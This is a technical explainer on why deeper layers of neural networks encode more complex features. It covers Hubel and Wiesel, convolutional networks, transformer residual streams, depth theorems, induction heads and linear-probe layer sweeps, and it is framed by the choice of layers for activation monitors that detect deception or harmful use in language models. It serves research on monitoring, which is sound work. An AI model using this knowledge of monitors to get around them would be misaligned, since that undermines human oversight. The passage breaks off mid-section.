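# Why deeper layers of neural networks encode more complex features, and which layers a monitor should read

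## Layers, activations and what counts as a complex feature

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The vector of numbers a layer produces for a given input is the activation at that layer. In a language model, each layer has one such vector for every token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Some properties of the input, such as the colour of a patch of sky, are easy to recover from the activations of the first layers. Others, such as whether the photograph shows a dog, usually become easy to recover only after several layers. Why this happens and how far it holds matters to developers who want to monitor a language model's activations for signs of deception or harmful use, because they must choose which layers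 to read.

### One image through a convolutional network

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies an eight-layer network. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers across the three colour planes. The first layer applies 96 filters, each a 7 by 7 grid of weights that moves across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixel values by the weights and sums the products, so the sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern of weights. The layer then sets negative sums to zero, keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood (max pooling) and normalises contrast across the filters. The resulting activation is 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers, and each number gives the strength of one pattern at one place.

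Layers 2 to 5 do much the same to the maps from the layer before. The fifth layer produces 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers, which locate patterns far less precisely but cover many more kinds of pattern. These numbers pass through two fully connected layers, in which every number depends on every number in the layer before. A final softmax layer then produces a probability for each class of object. Zeiler and Fergus chose the sizes of the layers, but the weights came from training on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 classes, and nobody specified what any filter should respond to.

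### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which have a different structure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer processes a prompt such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". An embedding first turns each token into a vector. A series of blocks then modifies these vectors, and each block consists of an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Finally, an unembedding converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Researchers usually count a whole block as one layer, so GPT-3 has 96 layers.

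An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from the vector at one token to the vector at another. Something computed at "Dallas" can in this way reach the position of "is". The MLP works on each position by itself. Neither component replaces the vector it works on. Both add their result to it, and the running total is the residual stream. After two layers, the vector at a given token is

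x₂ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where x₀ is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are what the attention layers added at that token, and m₁ and m₂ are what the MLPs added. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and neurons do cancel earlier contributions, by adding the negative of what they take in. Zeiler and Fergus's network has no such running total, and each of its layers receives only the output of the layer beneath.

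*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an Anthropic experiment on how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas prompt. The model first arrives at Texas, then combines "Texas" with "say a capital" to produce Austin. Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so finding it requires looking at the activations in between.

Activations can be read at three places in each transformer layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, collected activations from all three places in every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The first two contain only what one component contributes. In attention outputs, for instance, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found features of long-range context, short-range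 context and repeated sequences. The residual stream holds the sum of all contributions so far, and everything that later layers receive passes through it. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with imperfect reconstructions, the model predicted text worse, and the decline was consistently greater for the residual stream than for the other two places, although the reconstructions were about equally accurate. They conjecture that a single component contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in that component is small relative to the total.

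Models differ in their number of layers, so "layer 20" means little without the total. Layers in different models can be compared by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. When Lieberum and colleagues used only three layers per model, they chose layers 5, 12 and 19 of a 26-layer model, layers 9, 20 and 31 of a 42-layer model, and layers 10, 22 and 34 of a 46-layer model. These are about a fifth, just under half and just under three quarters of the way up each model. They number the first layer zero, and numbering from one would raise each relative depth by two to four percentage points.

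### Features, probes and monitors

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: the presence of grass, say, or the fact that the state in question is Texas. The obvious place to look for a feature is a single neuron, one number in the activation, but networks appear to represent many more features than they have neurons. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from one layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, which is about five times the number of neurons in that layer. Researchers therefore usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. An activation x is then approximately a weighted sum,

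x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction and each weight f gives the strength of that feature in the present input. For any one input most of the weights are zero. Lieberum and colleagues fit sums of this kind with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn the directions from billions of activations. They call the learned directions "latents", to keep them apart from the features that the model is supposed to contain.

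The idea that activations have this structure is a hypothesis, but a fair amount of evidence supports it. Some of that evidence comes from changing activations directly. When the researchers in the Anthropic experiment replaced the values that represented "antonym" with values for "synonym", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large".

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to predict a chosen property. If it succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the property is linearly readable at that layer. An activation monitor is a probe, or a set of probes, that runs while people use the model and flags inputs or outputs of concern.

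Information can be present in an activation without being linearly readable. Fel and colleagues give the example of an encrypted image. Encryption is reversible, so it destroys no information, but training a classifier on encrypted images is much harder without the key. An ordinary photograph is a milder case. Later layers have no access to the photograph except through its pixels, so they cannot add information about it, but they can put the existing information into a form that a linear probe can read.

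### Where the idea of a hierarchy comes from

The expectation that complexity grows with depth predates deep learning and comes from the physiology of vision. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of their 303 cells as simple and the other 70 as complex. A simple cell's receptive field, the region of the retina that influences its firing, divides into areas where light excites the cell and areas where light inhibits it. A map of these areas, made with small spots of light, roughly predicts how the cell will respond to other shapes. The best stimulus is typically a bar or edge at one angle and in one place. Maps made with spots did not predict the responses of complex cells,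 which also required a particular angle but responded to a bar anywhere in the field.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain the difference. A simple cell receives input from cells in the relay station between eye and cortex whose receptive fields lie in a row. A complex cell receives input from several simple cells that have the same preferred angle but staggered positions, so an edge that excites any of them tends to excite the complex cell. They called the scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally.

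In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) built a similar scheme into a computer simulation and repeated it over several stages. Each S-cell learns to detect a pattern at one position. A C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood detects its pattern, so its response stays the same when the input shifts slightly. In the last stage, each C-cell covers the whole input and responds to one learned shape wherever it appears. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, filtering does the job of the S-cells and max pooling does the job of the C-cells. Fukushima knew that the biological hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since some complex cells receive direct connections from the relay station, but he kept it as a description of the main flow of information.

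It was hard to establish what the middle layers of a trained network respond to, because only first-layer filters translate directly into pixels. Zeiler and Fergus addressed this by running the network backwards. They kept one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and undid the pooling and filtering layer by layer until they reached an image of the pattern that caused the activation. They did this for the nine strongest activations in each of a random sample of feature maps. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs in various poses. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* describes a similar order in the brain, where successive areas respond to edges, then to shapes and textures, then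 to specific objects. A weakness of the method, as the survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) points out, is that someone has to look at the images and decide what they show, usually a person who invented the method.

### Three meanings of "complex"

Fukushima described a visual hierarchy in which cells at higher stages respond to more complicated features, have larger receptive fields, and are less sensitive to shifts in position. In a network of his design, these properties change together because the same wiring produces all three, but in general they are separate. Feature complexity in the strict sense is the amount of computation required, meaning how much of the network has to run before the feature becomes linearly readable. Fel and colleagues condense this into a single score per feature. Span is the stretch of the input on which the feature depends. Abstraction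 is insensitivity to surface details such as position, lighting or wording.

A feature can span a lot of text and still require very little computation. Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers that have a single attention layer and no MLPs. These models can predict the next token from the current one, and they can also use patterns of the form "A … B C", in which a token A, possibly much earlier in the text, raises the probability that C follows B. For example, "Dallas" early in the text could make "Texas" more likely after "in".

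More computation does not necessarily produce more abstract features. The same researchers found what they call induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. These heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because one layer must first store, with each token, a record of the previous token so that a later layer can search those records. Yet in these small models, induction heads match only the exact token, not a synonym.

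Hubel and Wiesel observed that some complex cells in cats showed abstraction without a wide span. One cell had a receptive field only 3° across, a small part of what the cat could see, yet the exact position of a horizontal slit within that field was not critical. Complex cells had larger receptive fields than simple cells on average, but they did not need to cover much of the scene to respond to a feature at different positions.

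### What the claim about depth says

Given these distinctions, the central claim is that complex features tend to become linearly readable at later layers. This is nearly true by definition if "complex" means "needing more computation". It becomes an empirical claim when people judge complexity on other grounds and then check at which layer a probe succeeds. In Fel and colleagues' network, features that people would call simple, such as colours and lines, come early, while ears and structured objects come late.

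The claim that deeper layers encode more complex features is about when a feature first becomes readable, and late layers can hold simple features too. Colour stays readable throughout ResNet50, whose residual connections carry simple features from early layers to the last, and the running sum in a transformer allows the same. Simple features can survive even without such connections. Visualisation showed that one layer-5 map in Zeiler and Fergus' network responded to the grass in the background of photographs that otherwise seemed to have little in common.

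The most abstract layer may come before the last one. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023) measured complexity in VGG networks, a family of image classifiers, using redundancy between neurons. Complexity rose over the first several layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. The paper does not explain this pattern. In many large language models, too, abstract information is easiest to read near the middle. The same layer number can also correspond to different levels of complexity in different systems. Hubel and Wiesel remarked that neurones at the third stage of the frog's visual system match the complexity that the cat's visual pathway reaches only at the sixth.

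## Why stacking layers makes more complex features possible

Each layer works on what the layers before it have already computed. If f₁ is the function that the first layer applies, f₂ the second, and so on, the activation at layer l is

xₗ = fₗ(fₗ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x₀)) …))

and nothing in it can result from more than l steps in sequence. In a transformer, some terms of the residual stream have passed through fewer steps than that, but none has passed through more, if one block counts as one step.

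Stacking layers makes more complex features possible only if the layers are nonlinear. Two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, so a single linear layer could replace them. The same is true of any number of linear layers. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) prevents this by setting negative sums to zero.

Depth sets an upper limit on how complex a layer's features can be, but no lower limit. A ReLU layer can pass a positive number on unchanged, and a transformer layer can add nothing to the residual stream. A network can therefore compute a two-step feature at layer 2 and carry it to later layers, or not compute it until layer 20.

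The limit on how complex a function a network can represent also depends on the width of its layers. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) cites Cybenko's classical theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem sets no limit on the number of units, so the practical question is how many extra units it takes to make up for a missing layer.

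### Twenty units or a thousand

Telgarsky answered this question for a function of a single number x between 0 and 1, usually called the tent map. It equals 2x when x is at most ½ and 2(1 − x) when x is larger. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The graph of t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It does the same as x goes from ½ to 1, so t(t(x)) has four pieces. Each further application of t doubles the number of pieces. Applying t ten times gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, and a network can compute this function with ten layers of 2 units, or 20 units in all.

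A network with one hidden layer has to build the same zigzag as a weighted sum of ReLU units, each of which bends at one point as a function of x. A graph with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so the hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units. In general, adding two functions with a and b pieces gives at most a + b pieces, while composing them can give a × b. Telgarsky concludes that a ReLU network with l layers of m units has at most (2m)ˡ pieces. This bound grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of units per layer.

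The deep network can be so small because each layer folds its input. The first tent maps both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6, so whatever the later layers compute from 0.6 applies to both. After repeated folds, a single bend in the last layer appears in hundreds of places along the original input line.

Even approximating a deep network's function can take far more units in a shallow network. Telgarsky shows this with a classification task on 2ᵏ evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with 2 units in each of 2k layers classifies every point correctly. For k = 41, that is 164 units, while a two-layer network with up to 524,288 units per layer gets at least a third of the points wrong.

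*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to inputs of any dimension and to many kinds of unit, including those of convolutional networks. For every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units misses by an average of at least 1/64. At k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no 20-layer network with a million units can approximate its function well. A single extra layer can also matter. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2016) presents a function that a small three-layer network can express but that a two-layer network can approximate only if its width grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. This result depends on the input having many dimensions, whereas the tent map's input has only one.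 *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore attributes the advantage of depth for the tent map to hierarchical composition rather than high-dimensional geometry.

It is less clear how much this has to do with features such as dogs' faces or the capital of Texas. The theorems establish that depth can be exponentially more efficient "for some explicit functions", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and a zigzag with a thousand teeth is an unusual function to want a network to compute. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019) raises a common doubt about worst-case analysis, that it may not apply to the cases people meet in practice. The zigzag may also be fragile. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) considers the logistic map, a smooth relative of the tent, and notes that slight changes to the weights of a network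 that represents it can lead to very different behaviour once the map is iterated. The argument about composition still holds, but it needs examples closer to what networks actually do.

### How context widens

In a convolutional network, depth also determines how much of the image a unit can depend on. This region is the unit's receptive field, by analogy with Hubel and Wiesel's cells, and its width follows a simple recursion:

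rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) × jₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter at layer l, and jₗ₋₁ is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring units of the layer below, which equals the product of all strides up to that layer. Both r and j start at 1. With three layers of 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field's width grows from 1 to 3, 5 and then 7 pixels. Larger strides make it grow faster. Zeiler and Fergus's first layer uses 7-pixel filters with a stride of two, so a unit in the first 3 by 3 pooling layer covers a width of 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives such formulas for networks in general and provides software to calculate receptive fields.

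The recursion gives the largest region that can influence a unit, but most of the influence comes from a smaller area within it. In the three-layer example, 729 routes lead from the 49 pixels to the top unit, of which 49 start at the central pixel and one starts at each corner pixel. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian, or bell curve, and that the effective receptive field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. A unit whose theoretical receptive field contains a whole dog may therefore depend mainly on the dog's nose.

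In a transformer, attention in the first layer can already reach any earlier token, however far back. But a single attention layer cannot use the result of one search in another.

### Why an induction head needs two layers

Induction heads are the best-studied case. Suppose a text contains "Dallas Texas" and later "Dallas" again, and the model should predict "Texas". An attention head computes a query from the vector at the current token and a key from the vector at each earlier token, then copies information mainly from the positions whose keys match the query.

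In the first layer, the vector at "Texas" contains only that token's identity and position. A query from the second "Dallas" can match the first "Dallas", but copying from there only yields "Dallas". The query cannot pick out "Texas" because the vector there doesn't yet include the previous word. Once a first-layer head has added that word, a second-layer head can match its query to it and copy "Texas", the right answer. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for this, even without MLPs. The first layer can select tokens purely by relative position and the second purely by content.

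Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that no one-layer transformer can do this task unless it is very large. Their proof treats the transformer as a way for a sender to communicate with a receiver. The sender has k bits and the receiver wants one of them, but the sender does not know which, so the sender must transmit at least k bits in total. The transformer's input lists the k bits in a row, with a question mark before the wanted bit and a zero before each of the others, and ends with another question mark. An induction head at the final question mark finds the earlier one and outputs the token after it, which is the wanted bit.

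In a one-layer transformer, each head outputs a weighted average over positions, and each position's contribution depends only on the token there and on the final question mark. The sender can therefore add up the contributions of the bits without knowing the markers, and the receiver can add those of the markers. The sender's total takes roughly h × m × p bits, where h is the number of heads, m the dimension of the vectors and p the precision in bits. Since the message must be at least k bits long, h × m × p has to grow in proportion to k, and so to the input length n. The argument doesn't apply to two layers, because after the first layer the vector at each bit already contains information about the marker before it, so the sum no longer splits into one part for the sender and one for the receiver. With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay fixed while the precision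 grows as the logarithm of n.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments apply to recognising correctly nested brackets. But the bound is weak at realistic sizes. A single layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has h × m × p = 147,456, so the theorem does not rule out that it could solve the task for inputs of 100,000 tokens.

Sanford and colleagues cite work by Bietti and others, who found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on such a task but succeeded with two layers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small two-layer transformers that reached 99.99% accuracy on a synthetic task after a sudden drop in the loss, which coincided with the formation of induction heads in layer 2. When the researchers removed the layer-1 heads' direct contribution to the output but left their effect on layer 2 intact, accuracy fell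 by only 0.01 points. The layer-1 heads had contributed directly to the output earlier in training, but by the end they were useful almost entirely through their effect on layer 2.

### Chains of lookups

Some harder versions of the task don't need more layers. An induction head of order k looks for an earlier occurrence of the last k tokens instead of only the last one, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent such heads for every k. A task needs more layers when each lookup depends on the result of the previous one.

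Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky studied this as the k-hop task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024). In the sequence c d b c a b a, the last letter, a, also appears earlier, where b follows it, so one hop leads to b. That b also appears earlier, where c follows it, so two hops lead to c. By the same rule, three hops lead to d. ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down, so 2 layers are enough for one hop, 5 for eight hops and 11 for a thousand.

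The saving comes from processing all positions in parallel. After a transformer's initial layers, every position can hold the result of one hop from there. In the next layer, each position looks up the result held at the position it points to, which gives two hops. Another layer gives four hops, and another eight. In experiments, the depth that trained transformers needed for the task also grew logarithmically with the number of hops, and their internal workings resembled the theoretical construction.

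Whether fewer layers could be enough is not fully settled, because the proof that depth must grow with log k relies on an unproven conjecture. Many computer scientists accept the conjecture, which is about parallel computers that each have little memory compared with the input. It states that they need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one cycle of N points from two cycles of N/2.

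Layers limit how many operations a network can do in sequence, but the k-hop results show that a clever arrangement can fit eight dependent lookups into five layers. A feature that first appears at layer 5 may therefore summarise a longer chain of inference than its layer number suggests.

### How training spreads the work over layers

A network that can build features in stages won't necessarily do so. The training loss depends directly only on the network's output. Backpropagation computes how changing each weight would affect the loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights in every layer accordingly, but no term in the loss specifies what any intermediate layer should represent. Any order in what those layers represent is a side effect of making the output right.

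He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured one such side effect. They took networks trained to classify images and asked how well the activations at each layer separate the classes. Their measure, separation fuzziness, is

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

where SS_w is the covariance of the activations around the mean of their own class, SS_b is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, ⁺ stands for a generalised inverse and Tr for the sum of the diagonal entries. D is large when the classes overlap and small when each one forms a tight cluster far from the others. If each activation were a single number and two equally large classes had means of 1 and −1, D would simply be the variance within the classes.

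In a trained network, D shrinks by about the same factor at every layer:

Dₗ ≈ ρˡ D₀, with 0 < ρ < 1

For a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818. At that rate, fuzziness halves about every three and a half layers, and about 2% of it remains after 19 layers. He and Su trained nine networks of 4, 8 or 20 layers with three training algorithms, and in all nine the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of D was between −0.997 and −1.000.

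The regularity holds only for the training data and appears only late in training. In an untrained network, D may increase from layer to layer, and early in training the lower layers improve faster than the upper ones. The regularity disappears without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. In residual networks it holds from block to block but not from layer to layer. Adding layers does not always help. The best depths for three image datasets of increasing difficulty were 6, 10 and 12 layers, and on Fashion-MNIST the 20-layer networks ended with more fuzziness than the 8-layer ones. He and Su have no explanation for the mechanism behind the regularity.

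They also report that the law does not appear to hold for BERT, an early transformer language model. They suggest that language models may learn features of individual tokens at each layer instead of features of whole sentences. D concerns only the classes that the network has to output, so the law would still hold if every layer pushed shirts and coats a little further apart without any layer representing collars or sleeves. The law is good evidence that training tends to make each layer of an image classifier contribute equally to separating the classes, but it does not show what kind of feature each layer computes.

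### Data with a known hierarchy

Testing whether layers learn features of increasing level is easier with data whose levels are known in advance. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, constructed such data with the random hierarchy model, which generates each example from the top down. It replaces a class label, analogous to "portrait", with a group of s high-level features, analogous to face, body and background. It then replaces each of these with s features of the next level down, and so on for L levels, producing a string of d = sᴸ symbols. The network receives only the string and has to recover the label.

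Each replacement has m alternatives, chosen at random when the researchers set up the task. The alternatives are synonyms because swapping one for another leaves the feature above them unchanged. No group of symbols represents more than one feature. With m = 8, s = 2, L = 3 and 8 classes, there are 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible strings, even though each is only 8 symbols long.

A network could solve this task from the bottom up by recognising which groups of symbols are synonyms, replacing each group by one symbol, and repeating this L times. To test whether trained networks do something similar, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms at level l and measured how much the activation at layer k changed. They divided the average squared change by the average squared difference between the activations for two random inputs, so a value near 0 means that the swap barely affects the layer.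 Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers became insensitive to level-l synonyms from layer l + 1 onwards. Layer 2 was insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, layer 3 to those at the next level as well, and so on. Deeper layers were therefore more abstract, in the sense that they were insensitive to more surface details.

The number of training examples that these networks needed was

P* ≈ n_c mᴸ

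where n_c is the number of classes. For the example above this comes to 8 × 8³ = 4,096, out of 16.8 million possible strings. Because d = sᴸ, the formula amounts to a power of the input length. Two-layer networks needed a sizeable fraction of all possible strings, and that number grows exponentially with the length.

The formula has an intuitive derivation. Within any given class, synonyms occur equally often, so a network can detect them by their statistics if the differences between non-synonymous groups are larger than the sampling noise. If v is the number of symbols at each level, there are mv possible groups. The relative size of the real differences is about (mᴸ/mv)^(−1/2), and that of the sampling noise with P examples is about (P/(n_c mv))^(−1/2). The two are equal when P = n_c mᴸ, which is also where the networks began to ignore the differences between synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues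 showed that, in a simplified network, a single step of gradient descent gives synonyms the same representation once there are enough examples.

Depth alone was not enough for the networks to learn the task. When the researchers rearranged the rules so that no group of symbols was more frequent in one class than in another, deep convolutional networks performed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. The data were still hierarchical and the networks had the right number of layers to represent the hierarchy, but the low-level groups were no longer correlated with the label. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) calls learning without such correlations essentially impossible. Deep networks also failed in a training regime where the weights barely change and the hidden layers learn no new features.

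Cagnetta and colleagues believe that their results explain why representations become more complex with depth in real applications. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hierarchy that nobody specified, and under which conditions. But a network with L + 1 layers has barely enough layers to learn L levels, so it has little room to arrange them differently. The label is also at the top of the hierarchy, so the last layer has to represent the top level. A language model has dozens of layers, the number of levels in its data is unknown, and it predicts the next token, which is closer to the bottom of such a hierarchy than to the top.

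### Possible order and actual order

Depth separation and the lower bounds for lookup tasks are theorems about what networks of a given size can represent with any weights, including weights that training would never reach. Applying them to a feature in a language model requires knowing the minimum number of layers the feature needs. Nobody knows that number for "this statement is false" or "this request is harmful", and it may be very hard to prove one. The tent-map argument relies on extreme oscillation. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that for better-behaved functions, proving that networks of depth 6 or more are insufficient would require overcoming the natural-proofs barrier, a well-known obstacle in complexity theory.

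Even if we knew the minimum number of layers each feature needs, we could not infer the order in which features appear. Suppose a 32-layer model needs at least two layers to work out whether a noun is plural and at least eight to detect irony. Irony then cannot become readable before layer 8. But no theorem would prevent the model from detecting irony at layer 8 and plurals at layer 20, since the minimums only rule out layers that are too early.

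The best theoretical reason to expect simple features first is that complex features are built from them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to represent Texas before it could combine Texas with "say a capital", and an induction head can't search the record of the previous token until that record exists. This dependence determines the order of features in a chain, but not how many layers separate them. Some evidence suggests that the late layers of language models build little on one another, which would make the chains shorter than the number of layers allows. If two features do not depend on each other, as may be true of plurals and irony, only measurement can show which becomes readable first.

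## How probes measure what each layer makes readable

To find the layer at which a property becomes readable, researchers train the same kind of linear probe on every layer of a network and compare the scores, a procedure called a layer sweep. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced it for image networks. Two other groups independently began probing the intermediate layers of language networks that year, according to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019).

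### The steps of a layer sweep

Take ResNet50, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and suppose that the property of interest is the class itself. The network has finished training and its weights stay frozen, so the measurement cannot alter what it measures. The researcher runs labelled photographs through the network and records the activation h at each layer. For each layer separately, the researcher then fits

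p = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W and the vector b turn the activation into one score per class, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b to raise the probability of the correct class. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and a probe's poor score reflects the activations rather than an unlucky training run. The researcher then scores every probe on photographs outside its training set and plots the scores against relative depth.

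Alain and Bengio saved large networks' activations to disk, which let them train probes on about 6,000 examples per second instead of 100. Some early layers of image networks have millions of activations, enough for a probe to overfit, so for one network they kept a random 1,000 activations per layer. For ResNet50, they pooled each feature map into a single number.

The probe's error on ResNet50 fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.76 after block 7, 0.51 after block 13 and 0.31 after block 16, the last. Random guessing would give 0.999. The only rise was from 0.76 to 0.77 between blocks 7 and 8. The comparison slightly favours later blocks, because after pooling the probe received 256 numbers from block 1 and 2,048 from block 16. But the larger input cannot fully explain the improvement, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, which all gave the probe 1,024 numbers.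 The gradual improvement is a by-product of training the network's output, like the steady separation of classes that He and Su later measured.

Probes can also reveal faults that don't show up in the loss. Alain and Bengio trained a network of 128 fully connected layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an extra connection that bypassed the first half of the network. The connection made the network trainable, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

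### Less information, better probes

All the information about the photograph at block 16 has come through block 1, and yet the probe at block 16 does far better. This looks like a contradiction of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If h₁ depends only on the photograph and h₂ only on h₁, then

I(label; h₂) ≤ I(label; h₁) ≤ I(label; photograph)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that a reader with unlimited computing power could learn about the label. Whether a photograph shows a lion is at most one bit, and no layer can add to what the pixels contain about it.

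A linear probe can do very little computation. Suppose the input is a single number x and the label is 1 when x is above 1 or below −1. A linear probe on x can only apply one threshold, so it fails. If a layer computes ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), their sum is positive exactly when the label is 1, so a linear probe on these two values succeeds. It succeeds even though the layer has discarded information, since every x between −1 and 1 now gives the same pair of zeros.

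The encrypted image from Fel and colleagues is the extreme case, since decrypting it adds no information but makes the picture readable. Alain and Bengio make the same point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of its file. The printout contains more information than the photograph, but nobody could recognise the lion from it in time to escape. A measure called V-information formalises this idea by counting only the information that a given class of readers can extract.

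In a language model, the inequality applies to the activations at all tokens together, not to the vector at any one token. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so a single token's vector can gain information from one layer to the next. This explains why probes on word embeddings, which contain no context, do much worse than probes on later layers in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). A rising curve in a language model can therefore reflect new information at the token, existing information in a more readable form, or both.

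### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from almost any activation that preserves the input, so we can learn little about the network from the probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang tested how serious this problem is on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. They trained probes to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech, then trained the same probes on a control task. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "run" might always count as an adjective. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

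On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its extra tenth of a point on the real task may come from its capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. These results favour linear probes for tagging. On the harder task of identifying which word each word depends on grammatically, however, probes with hidden layers were more accurate, even after the researchers had tuned them for selectivity. The layer evidently contained some information about syntax that simpler probes could not read.

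Control tasks can change which layer looks best. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses the word's identity as a shortcut to its part of speech.

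Voita and Titov offer a different remedy, which measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each for 45 tags. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. They retrain on everything sent so far, Alice sends a larger batch, and so on until Bob has all the labels. The total is

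L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K the number of possible labels, and pᵢ the probability from the probe trained on the batches before example i. If a simple rule links activations to labels, the probe finds it early and the code stays short. If the probe has to memorise each word, Alice keeps paying. Another version of the method charges for the probe's weights directly, and the two agree closely.

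Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers:

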